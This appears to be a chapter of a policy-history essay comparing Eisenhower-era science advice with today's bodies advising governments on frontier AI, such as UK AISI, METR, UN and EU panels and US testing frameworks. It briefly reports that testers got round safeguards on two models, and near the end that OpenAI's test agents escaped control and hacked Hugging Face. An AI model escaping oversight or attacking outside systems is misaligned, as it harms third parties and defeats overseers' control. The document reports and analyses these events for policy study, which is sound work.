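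Roland and the sceptics disagree about why Eisenhower listened to his science advisers. Roland thinks they earned Eisenhower's trust by giving good advice. The sceptics think they kept it because they shared his suspicion of the arms build-up and because Sputnik had made scientists politically valuable. If Roland is right, another government could hope to get similar results by choosing good people and giving them access, but if the sceptics are right, its leader might still ignore them.

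A good committee, a receptive president and a national scare all arrived together under Eisenhower, so neither side can settle the question by describing those years in more detail. The years before and after are more useful because some of these conditions changed while others stayed the same.

| Period | Where the committee sat | The president's attitude | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman, 1951–53 | Office of Defense Mobilization | Rarely consulted it | Very little |
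| Eisenhower, 1953–57 | Office of Defense Mobilization | Sympathetic, but saw no need for a scientist in the White House | A major study of surprise attack, but little regular influence |
| Eisenhower, 1957–61 | White House | Sought its advice and trusted its chairmen | The changes of 1958; less progress on arms control |
| Kennedy, 1961–63 | White House | Consulted Wiesner often, but cared less for staff work | A report on pesticides; defeat over the Moon programme |
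| Johnson, 1963–69 | White House | Found it elitist | A report on the environment; conflict over Vietnam |

The second and third rows show that Eisenhower alone was not enough. In 1953 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's wartime research chief, told officials of the new administration that they needed a scientist in the White House. According to Wang, an aide replied that they could always call one in. Bush answered that a group of generalists might not know when they needed technical advice, and that he had seen "fool things" done there for that reason. Eisenhower accepted Bush's view only after Sputnik. He moved the committee in the same weeks, so we cannot tell how much difference the move made by itself.

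### PSAC under Kennedy and Johnson

The change of president in 1961 is easier to interpret because much else stayed the same. Four days after the 1960 election, Kistiakowsky told Paul Nitze, a member of Kennedy's transition team, that the new president would need a strong advisory system to manage the growing research budget, and an adviser early enough to help fill the scientific posts in the agencies. Kennedy soon chose Wiesner, who had belonged to PSAC since 1957. Eleven of the seventeen PSAC members that AIP lists for 1960 were still serving in 1962, and Kistiakowsky stayed until 1963.

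The advisory structure also survived. *Advice and Dissent* describes a committee that met in Washington two days a month and supervised panels with several hundred scientists in total. The adviser's staff became the Office of Science and Technology in 1962.

Even so, the committee lost influence. Roland writes that Kennedy consulted Wiesner often but preferred dealing personally with people at every level of his administration, which left less room for a committee's reports. PSAC's members also disagreed with Kennedy's commitment to human spaceflight, which, according to Hamblin, they considered a colossal misuse of resources. Eisenhower had welcomed much the same advice from them.

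The committee still did good work under Kennedy. In 1963 it published *Use of Pesticides*, which supported Rachel Carson's warnings in *Silent Spring* against indiscriminate pesticide use, despite powerful opposing interests. The treaty banning most nuclear tests followed that year. Bridger, in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, describes it as the culmination of an effort by elite physicists that had begun after Sputnik. The largest arms-control success to which PSAC's scientists contributed therefore came under a president who relied on the committee less than Eisenhower had. It required years of earlier work and a president who could reach an agreement with the Soviet Union.

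Under Johnson, the gap between the committee's work and its influence widened. Hornig was science adviser for five years, longer than anyone else who chaired PSAC, but he told Pielke and Klein that he knew of no occasion when Johnson had wanted him to arbitrate a scientific question. Some members spoke out against the Vietnam War, and the committee doubted that superior technology would win it. This increased Johnson's dislike of a group he already thought elitist. Yet in 1965 the committee published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, which included an early warning about human-caused climate change.

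On this evidence, the structure helped produce good reports, but the president largely decided whether they affected his own policy. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, also put much of the blame on presidents. He wrote in *Scientific Advice And Presidential Choice* that science had advanced enormously since the war, but that presidents had not visibly improved at finding and using scientists' advice.

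Some of the decline may have come from the spread of expertise through the agencies, rather than from the structure or the president. Pielke and Klein cite figures showing that about 350 scientists advised the federal government in 1950, many of them friends or friends of friends, and that by 2003 there were about 8,000 on some 400 committees. With more expertise in the agencies, a president had less need of a single distinguished adviser. PSAC may have contributed to this in 1958, when it helped give the Pentagon its own research director.

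Ronald Reagan had a White House Science Council but announced his plan for a missile shield in 1983 without consulting it. John Bardeen, a Nobel laureate who had served on PSAC under Eisenhower, resigned from the council in protest. Jimmy Carter's adviser, Frank Press, told him that the country could not get 20 percent of its energy from renewable sources by 2000. Carter agreed with the assessment but adopted the goal anyway for political reasons. Nixon seems to have taken David's advice to fly the last two Moon missions and postpone the second until after the 1972 election. That story comes from David, but it suggests that a president hostile to science advisers may still accept advice that solves a political problem for him.

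Historians could test this better by examining individual recommendations. Starting with Beckler's summary of the panels' work, they could record what Eisenhower thought before each piece of advice, what he did afterwards, and whether the advice proved right. The most revealing cases would be those where the committee told him something he did not want to hear. Roland's explanation would look much stronger if he often changed his mind, while the sceptics would have the better case if he mostly acted on advice he already agreed with. The spaceflight panel is little help, because he had objected to the cost before he heard its findings. A new committee on AI could keep such a record from its first meeting by writing down, before its advisers report, what the leader intends to do.

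## Four views of who should advise governments on frontier AI

In 1957 a president could get technical advice on missiles from the armed services, their contractors or PSAC. A head of government today has more sources of advice on frontier AI. Some people think leaders should rely, as Eisenhower did, on a few trusted scientists who work in private. Others favor a government agency that tests models itself, independent panels that publish their reports, or advice from the people who build the technology. Governments use several of these arrangements at once, and some people take part in more than one, but the arguments for them conflict.

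### A few scientists close to the leader

The case for a confidential group comes mostly from PSAC's defenders. They were thinking of missiles and research budgets, so applying their case to AI involves some guesswork. A leader dealing with AI hears from companies that want few rules and from ministries with programmes to defend, and needs someone who can notice when their claims are technically weak. Vannevar Bush pointed out in 1953 that generalists may not know when they need technical advice, which is at least as true of AI as it was of rockets. An adviser who works nearby can raise a problem before anyone asks about it.

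Privacy makes it easier for an adviser to be frank. An adviser can tell a prime minister that a company's safety claims are weak, or that the government's own AI policy rests on a mistake, without starting a public quarrel or moving a share price. The adviser can also give a rough answer now and correct it next month. PSAC's panels worked this way, and some reported within weeks.

PSAC's history also shows that a leader may stop listening, as Johnson did, and that a group of old colleagues may share the same blind spots. Outsiders cannot easily catch the group's mistakes because they do not know what it said. When Kistiakowsky told the National Security Council that science alone did not justify a Moon landing, only the people in the room could challenge him.

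The closest thing to this arrangement today may be in Britain. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, lists its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the Prime Minister's AI adviser too. Kistiakowsky also combined a post close to the head of government with a leading role in a technical body, PSAC. But most PSAC members had jobs outside government, while Leung's colleagues at the institute work for a government department. The institute's outside advisory board advises the institute, not the Prime Minister.

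### An agency that tests models itself

An adviser who cannot run tests must rely on the AI company's tests, much as Hornig's spaceflight panel relied on NASA's figures. A permanent agency can run its own tests and reuse the methods when the next model arrives a few months later. It can also hire full-time staff, whereas a part-time professor may quickly fall behind the field.

A well-established example is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government created in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee chair in February 2025 that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister added that the institute works with the national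 security community and with companies, and tries to make the assessment of AI risks more rigorous. By its own count it has more than 100 technical staff. Its senior researchers have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government recently renamed it CAISSI.

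Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain's October 2026 budget package included an additional £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the same package as a way to help British AI firms grow. The institute is therefore part of a government that wants the industry to succeed. It also sits inside the technology department, whereas Eisenhower's scientists at least worked outside the departments whose missiles they reviewed.

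UK AISI has no legal power over the companies. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it any. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange in June 2026 in which a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch. The peer said some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, yet Anthropic released the model. British law did not require the company to wait for the institute's approval, and the peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both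 models before launch. The exchange does not show how serious the weaknesses were, or whether Anthropic fixed any of them first.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on AI while having to act carefully as calls for regulation grow. This is probably difficult partly because the institute needs the companies' goodwill. They may let it see models early because it cannot stop a launch. If so, giving it that power might make them less willing to cooperate, unless the law also required them to.

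Parliament has also had trouble getting access to the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. An agency inside the government works first for ministers, even when it publishes much of its research.

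The institute can also go straight to the Prime Minister. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham's office published the four-page letter the next day. That afternoon he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027.

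Kistiakowsky would have been familiar with short technical warnings from an official to a head of government, but he would not have expected one to be published within a day. The quick publication makes it hard to tell whether the letter persuaded Burnham or whether the directors wrote it to support a speech he already meant to give.

### Amodei's proposal for outside testing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislation that would give testers more authority than UK AISI has. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for a law. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

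Three of the principles concern what the government and outside experts would know. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them as follows:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
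- **Mandatory testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, along with other national security risks. The government could block a public release, and also a company's internal training or use of a model.
- **Evaluators inside the companies.** Every frontier company would give embedded outsiders "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

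The other two principles concern the speed of AI development. One is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human involvement. A company might, for instance, have to wait for a set period before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The other would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei would combine these limits with tighter controls on selling chips to China, so that slowing down at home did not let China take the lead.

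Under this plan, a technical finding could lead to a legal order, which a PSAC report could not do. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials do not make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval his view that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

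The proposal may not advance soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their Senate leadership has promised AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, however, thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

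In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to try out embedded evaluators by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it is letting outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

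Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of the arrangement. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It added that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

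METR therefore saw far more than an outside panel would have, but readers have to take a good deal on trust. They are in a similar position to a citizen in 1960 who knew that PSAC had seen the secret papers but could read only its conclusions, if even those. An important difference is that the papers PSAC read belonged to the government, so the president could usually see them too, whereas the company decides who else may see what METR saw. A law of the kind Amodei proposes could partly address this by giving regulators a right to the evidence the public cannot see.

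### Independent panels that publish

Most governments have no equivalent of PSAC or the UK AISI. A public scientific report may be their only technical advice on frontier AI that does not come from a company or another country's officials. Publication lets other scientists find mistakes, and no leader can quietly suppress the findings. The report can also show where experts disagree, so that a minister does not mistake one adviser's opinion for a consensus.

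The International AI Safety Report does this on a large scale. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. An advisory panel with nominees from about 30 countries and several international organisations supports the work. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025, followed in February 2026 by the second full edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend particular policies, and no government has to respond to it.

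The United Nations has a more formal body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, explains that the General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Members serve three-year terms and come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates.

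The UN's proposed scientific panel on AI draws on a much wider group than a few old friends from two neighbouring universities. IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists nominees from Iran, Israel, Nigeria, Russia, Senegal and the United States, among many other countries, and notes that the list reflects gender balance. Such a panel can speak to governments that would never share secrets with one another, but its members may find it harder to agree on anything specific, as David Beckler thought PSAC's members did once they became a more varied group.

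The United Nations (2026) released the panel's first output, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. A full report is due in 2027, and the panel also plans shorter briefs on particular subjects. The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, human rights and children. According to the report, a basic difficulty is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

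The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific agreement and disagreement while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Hornig's panel made a similar distinction. The statements that accompanied the launch were less restrained. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the risks were "too high" on the present course. Whether a risk is too high depends partly on what a person is willing to accept, and Gilpin thought scientists could not keep that kind of judgement out of their advice.

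Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report can make a company hand over documents. Both depend on published research and on what companies, governments and their own experts choose to share. If a company discovers something alarming in a model it has not released, those experts may be among the last to hear about it.

The European Union's panel has a stronger legal basis. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the European Commission selects scientists for current expertise and independence from AI providers. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and help it develop ways to test those models. They must declare their interests publicly and protect confidential information.

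Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons, if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for stricter rules. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, carry out its own evaluation and, if necessary, require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also request information from a company when the panel needs it. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules.

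An alert reaches Commission officials who have the power to act, but it does not oblige them to. The peer who questioned the British minister wanted the testing institute itself to be able to stop a launch. The EU's arrangement leaves that decision with the Commission, so the scientists can warn of a danger without having to defend a ban. Alerts also go first to an office in Brussels, and the public may learn of them later or only in part.

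The publishing bodies overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on UK AISI's advisory board, and UK AISI hosts the staff who support the report. If the three bodies reach similar conclusions, a government should not treat those conclusions as fully independent.

### Advice from the people who build AI

The companies that build frontier models usually know more about them than anyone else does. Their staff see a model while it is still training, read the results of failed experiments and know which safeguards they added at the last minute. Anthropic conceded this when it said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. On this argument, a government that keeps the companies at a distance will get advice that is less influenced by their interests, but also less current and less specific.

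This is the most plausible reasoning behind the 2026 membership of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the present-day outside council that advises the US president. Its members are mostly technology executives and investors. In his January 2025 order re-establishing PCAST, President Trump said it should bring together people from universities, industry and government to help the United States stay ahead in science and technology. If the main aim is to win a technological race, it makes some sense to consult the people competing in it. Federal law requires PCAST to hold most of its meetings in public, so in that respect it is more open than PSAC was.

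PSAC and its panels included people from industry, so the idea would not have seemed strange to Eisenhower's scientists. But executives were a minority on PSAC, and few members stood to gain or lose a fortune from one piece of advice.

Builders can also act on their own conclusions. According to Stanton, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). The company also now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future ones. No government adviser could have arranged either change so quickly. The White House relied on companies' willingness to act on their own in September 2026, when Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety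 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the terms as voluntary and lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Critics doubt that companies will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares publicly. He asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Mowshowitz, who supports much of Amodei's proposed legislation, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He worries that Anthropic, by racing to set an example, also pushes its rivals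 to race.

Amodei, one of the best-known builders of frontier AI, agrees with part of this. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since one careless company could put the public at risk. This advice to governments is more credible than a request to be left alone would be, though a company in the lead may have less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down.

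### Where the four views part

The bodies differ most in what they can see and in what happens after they report.

| Body | Whom it advises | What it may see | Does it publish? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC under Eisenhower | The president and departments | Secret government papers | Seldom | Nothing, unless an official acts |
| UK AISI | British ministers | Models that companies share, some before release | Research and some findings | Companies may fix problems or release anyway |
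| METR inside Anthropic | The company and the public | Much of what an employee sees | Conclusions, after the company's redactions | The company decides |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments in general | Mostly published research | Yes | No duty to respond |
| UN panel | UN member states | Mostly published research | Yes | Discussion between governments |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission's AI Office | Company documents the Commission requests for it | Alerts go to the AI Office | The Commission may investigate or restrict a model |
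| PCAST | The US president | What members know from their own companies | Reports and most meetings | Nothing, unless the president acts |

These views differ on whether advisers should have any power of their own. Simmons thought the White House science office lost credibility when it gained formal authority and began promoting programmes, which is a reason to keep advisers and decision-makers apart. Amodei and the peer in the House of Lords would reply that a warning is not much use if a company can still release the model. The EU's approach might satisfy both sides if the Commission is willing to act on an alert.

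The four views also differ on who should control the evidence. Clearances gave PSAC most of the access it needed, because the government already had the papers. UK AISI and METR need good relations with the companies to see company evidence, PCAST's members bring knowledge from their own companies, and the UN panel largely works without inside information. People who think the decisive facts are already public will see little harm in working that way. Those who think the most important facts are inside the companies will want testers with a legal right of entry, or will conclude that only the people building the systems can advise.

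Even with the same evidence, advisers could disagree about how firm an answer to give. Eisenhower wanted his scientists to tell him whether a missile would work, while the UN panel's job includes recording disagreement. A leader who has to decide this month whether to oppose a release may find an account of the disagreement frustrating, and an annual report will probably come out after the model is released. But a quick, confident answer given privately by a few people could be wrong, and fewer people would be able to notice the mistake.

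Advisers' own interests, and who will read their advice, can also affect what they say. Cohen told Stanton that the public needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies", but it is hard to find enough of it, since several of UK AISI's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Publishing the advice lets outsiders look for bias, but it also gives advisers a reason to write with the press in mind. Burnham's office published the institute's letter within a day, so the institute's directors will write the next one knowing that it may be published too.

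## Access to secret information

UK AISI can test a model before launch only if the company agrees. Kistiakowsky rarely needed anyone's agreement but the president's, because the government owned the secret papers he needed and the president could order a department to show them to PSAC's cleared members.

### Clearances and the president's authority

The special assistant's office held a lot of secret material. The Eisenhower Library describes a separate Top Secret file on subjects such as Soviet missiles, reconnaissance satellites and Argus, a 1958 experiment with nuclear explosions in the outer atmosphere. Another folder covers procedures for sending intelligence to the office. Even scientists with clearances needed someone to arrange for the papers to reach them.

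Clearances also came in layers. George Rathjens, who followed strategic weapons on Kistiakowsky's staff, gave an example in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (1986). He was on a committee that visited the Omaha headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. Its commander, General Thomas Power, wanted a new bomber, the B-70, and told the visitors that the Soviet Union would soon have many suitable targets for it. His evidence was satellite photographs, which only two of the visitors had clearance to see. Clearing the others required approval from Washington, but Power cleared them himself. The photographs showed railway spurs and roads in remote areas, which Power said would become missile sites. When the visitors asked how he knew, he could say only that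 he believed it.

Rathjens later heard that Power got a mild reprimand. Power had shared a secret because he thought it would help him win an argument, and a department that controls secrets can often reveal them when doing so helps its case. But once the visitors had the photographs, they could see how little the photographs proved.

A president could overrule a department that withheld its papers. Eisenhower did something close to this in the last months of his presidency, when he sent Kistiakowsky to Omaha to examine the plan for nuclear war.

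### The review of the first unified war plan

In 1960 the Pentagon combined the armed services' plans for nuclear attack into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version was called SIOP-62, after fiscal year 1962. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) explains that a new joint staff wrote it in Omaha in a few months. General Power directed both this staff and Strategic Air Command, and most of the staff were his own officers, who used methods they already knew.

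According to Rathjens, Navy leaders feared that the Air Force would use the plan to gain an advantage in the competition between the two services. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, spoke to Kistiakowsky and, with help from the president's naval aide, got a review under way. Eisenhower worried that the plan would produce demands for still more weapons, and he gave Kistiakowsky written instructions to go and examine it. Kistiakowsky claimed to be reluctant, but Rathjens suspected that he relished the job.

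Rathjens went out first and spent a couple of days with the planners. He then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville, a senior CIA official, for briefings on 3–5 November 1960, just before Kennedy was elected. The president's instructions seem to have secured their access, as Rathjens recalled no attempt to keep them out. Working out what the briefings meant was harder. The planners emphasised how objective their method was and how much of it they had computerised. They scored targets by military worth, grouped neighbouring ones, chose the points where weapons should explode, and assigned bombers and missiles to each point.

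In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky was unconvinced by the claim to objectivity. He found that so many steps depended on judgement that the scores and calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". In two important parts of the plan, the staff had worked out an answer by machine and then redone it by judgement. Although he had spent much of the war designing explosives, the logic of the procedure for assigning weapons was "not wholly clear" to him.

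### How many weapons for each target

In documents released decades later, the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, found that the plan for a full American strike before a Soviet attack would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, or about three per target. If the Soviet Union had struck first, the American forces on high alert would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 targets, or more than two per target. The targets included at least 130 cities. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) adds estimates of 104 million dead in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

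Some duplication was sensible, because a weapon might fail or be shot down. The planners sometimes aimed a submarine's missile, a land-based missile and a bomber at the same target, so that one could still hit it if the others were lost. The more certain they wanted to be, the more weapons they needed. Rathjens remembered a goal of 97 percent certainty for many targets, when a single weapon had perhaps a 50 to 70 percent chance of getting through.

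Suppose each weapon has a 60 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is then 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 84 percent for two weapons, 94 percent for three and 97 percent for four. A planner who wants 80 percent certainty needs two weapons for each target, and one who wants 97 percent needs four. Rathjens thought the difference hardly mattered for deterring a Soviet attack, but the higher standard greatly increased the number of bombers and missiles that the Air Force could say it required.

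The declassified histories support the general pattern he described. Burr reports that the high command wanted at least a 75 percent assurance that weapons would reach their targets, and that the planners averaged 85 percent. Work by the historian David Rosenberg, cited in Unredacted, suggests that they sought as much as 97 percent for the first 200 aim points. Radiation from the strikes would also have exceeded limits set by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

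Rathjens recalled 26 years later that, with time left at the end of a visit, he had asked for an atlas and picked the Soviet city that looked most like Hiroshima. The plan assigned it one weapon of about four megatons, some 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and three more of over a megaton each. The National Security Archive gives a smaller figure for a city the size of Nagasaki, three 80-kiloton weapons, together about eleven times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Rathjens was speaking from memory and admitted that he found it hard to separate what he had known at the time from what he had read since.

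### What Kistiakowsky recommended

Kistiakowsky's written report was milder than his assistant's recollections. He told Eisenhower that the staff was following its orders and making effective use of intelligence. He called the plan "the best that could be expected under the circumstances" and thought it "should be put into effect". But he also recommended that they immediately start reviewing the orders and methods, before anyone wrote the next plan.

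His most interesting warning was that mistakes in the method would matter more with smaller forces. With so many weapons available, they did little to reduce the expected damage. But if the planners used the same method for the weapons that might survive a surprise attack, they would assign those weapons inefficiently and underestimate what they could do. Poor arithmetic would then give the military apparent "evidence" that it needed more weapons. Few officials outside Omaha could have spotted this, and Eisenhower could hardly have learned it from the services competing for the money.

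The State Department's published text still omits many passages about targeting, so Kistiakowsky may have been blunter than it shows. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that he questioned the level of damage the planners demanded, the overkill (destroying a target several times over) and the effect on how many weapons the country would need.

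Rathjens said that Eisenhower was visibly upset by the findings, which confirmed his worst fears, and expressed doubts about Power. Eisenhower reportedly said later that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Rathjens expected a new commander in Omaha within a week and was astonished when Eisenhower did nothing. Eisenhower had little time left in office, but Rathjens attributed the inaction mostly to the president's temperament.

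On 1 and 2 December the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs went to Omaha to hear about the plan. *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* called Power's presentation "very comprehensive and very smooth". The staff finished the plan that month, and it took effect on 1 April 1961.

The criticism had some later influence. By the time the Pentagon began to reconsider its strategy, the Army, the Navy and commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific had raised objections similar to Kistiakowsky's. According to Burr, Power was unimpressed and wanted to keep the existing orders. The Joint Chiefs overruled him with new guidance, partly to satisfy Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, who wanted ways to attack military targets without destroying cities. The next plan, which took effect in August 1962, offered five forms of attack. It was still enormously destructive, with about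 80 weapons for the Moscow area alone.

The president's order therefore gave Kistiakowsky nearly all the access he needed, and he used it to find a real weakness in the plan. He did not use that access to try to stop the plan, and Eisenhower let it go ahead. The reviewers were not neutral, since the Navy had encouraged the visit for its own reasons and Rathjens already believed a much smaller force would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. But without the Navy's complaint, Eisenhower might not have known there was anything to look for.

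### The June 2026 framework

Rathjens could ask for an atlas and look up a city because the plan belonged to the government. A frontier AI company owns its model, its internal test results and its incident records. To see these, a president needs a law, a contract or the company's consent.

The Trump administration's main arrangement relies on consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires officials to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The president's science adviser is one of several officials the director consults.

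A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing falls into this category. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The government must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

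This could give officials access to a powerful model, possibly well before the public can use it. But the order provides for access only to the model, so a company that joins does not have to hand over its own test results, training data or records of past incidents. And because the test measures cyber capabilities, a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone.

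Outsiders know little about how the arrangement works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House does not plan to publish it. Companies submit closed models, whose inner workings they do not release, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

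In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner calls this a de facto licensing system. He points out that outsiders cannot be certain which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain, whose institute tests American models.

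He made the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including some of its own employees, and complied by disabling both models for all customers. The models returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the administration approved. Conner concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

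Conner works for a liberal advocacy group that distrusts Trump, and much of his article is about how a president could abuse this power. But he accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His account makes it easy to see why a company would volunteer.

Such pressure is still a poor substitute for the president's order to the planners in Omaha. Export controls can keep a model off the market, but they do not give officials the right to read a company's files. A company under threat will probably share something, perhaps a lot, but officials will have trouble telling whether it has left anything out. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September has the same weakness.

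### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, gives their findings and unusually full details of the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. Both are AI safety organisations.

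They had better evidence than Kistiakowsky did. He relied heavily on briefings, while they could study more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had a comparable amount of time, spending six days at OpenAI, while the two trips to Omaha lasted four or five days in all. OpenAI had planned on only two days but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They considered the company very forthcoming.

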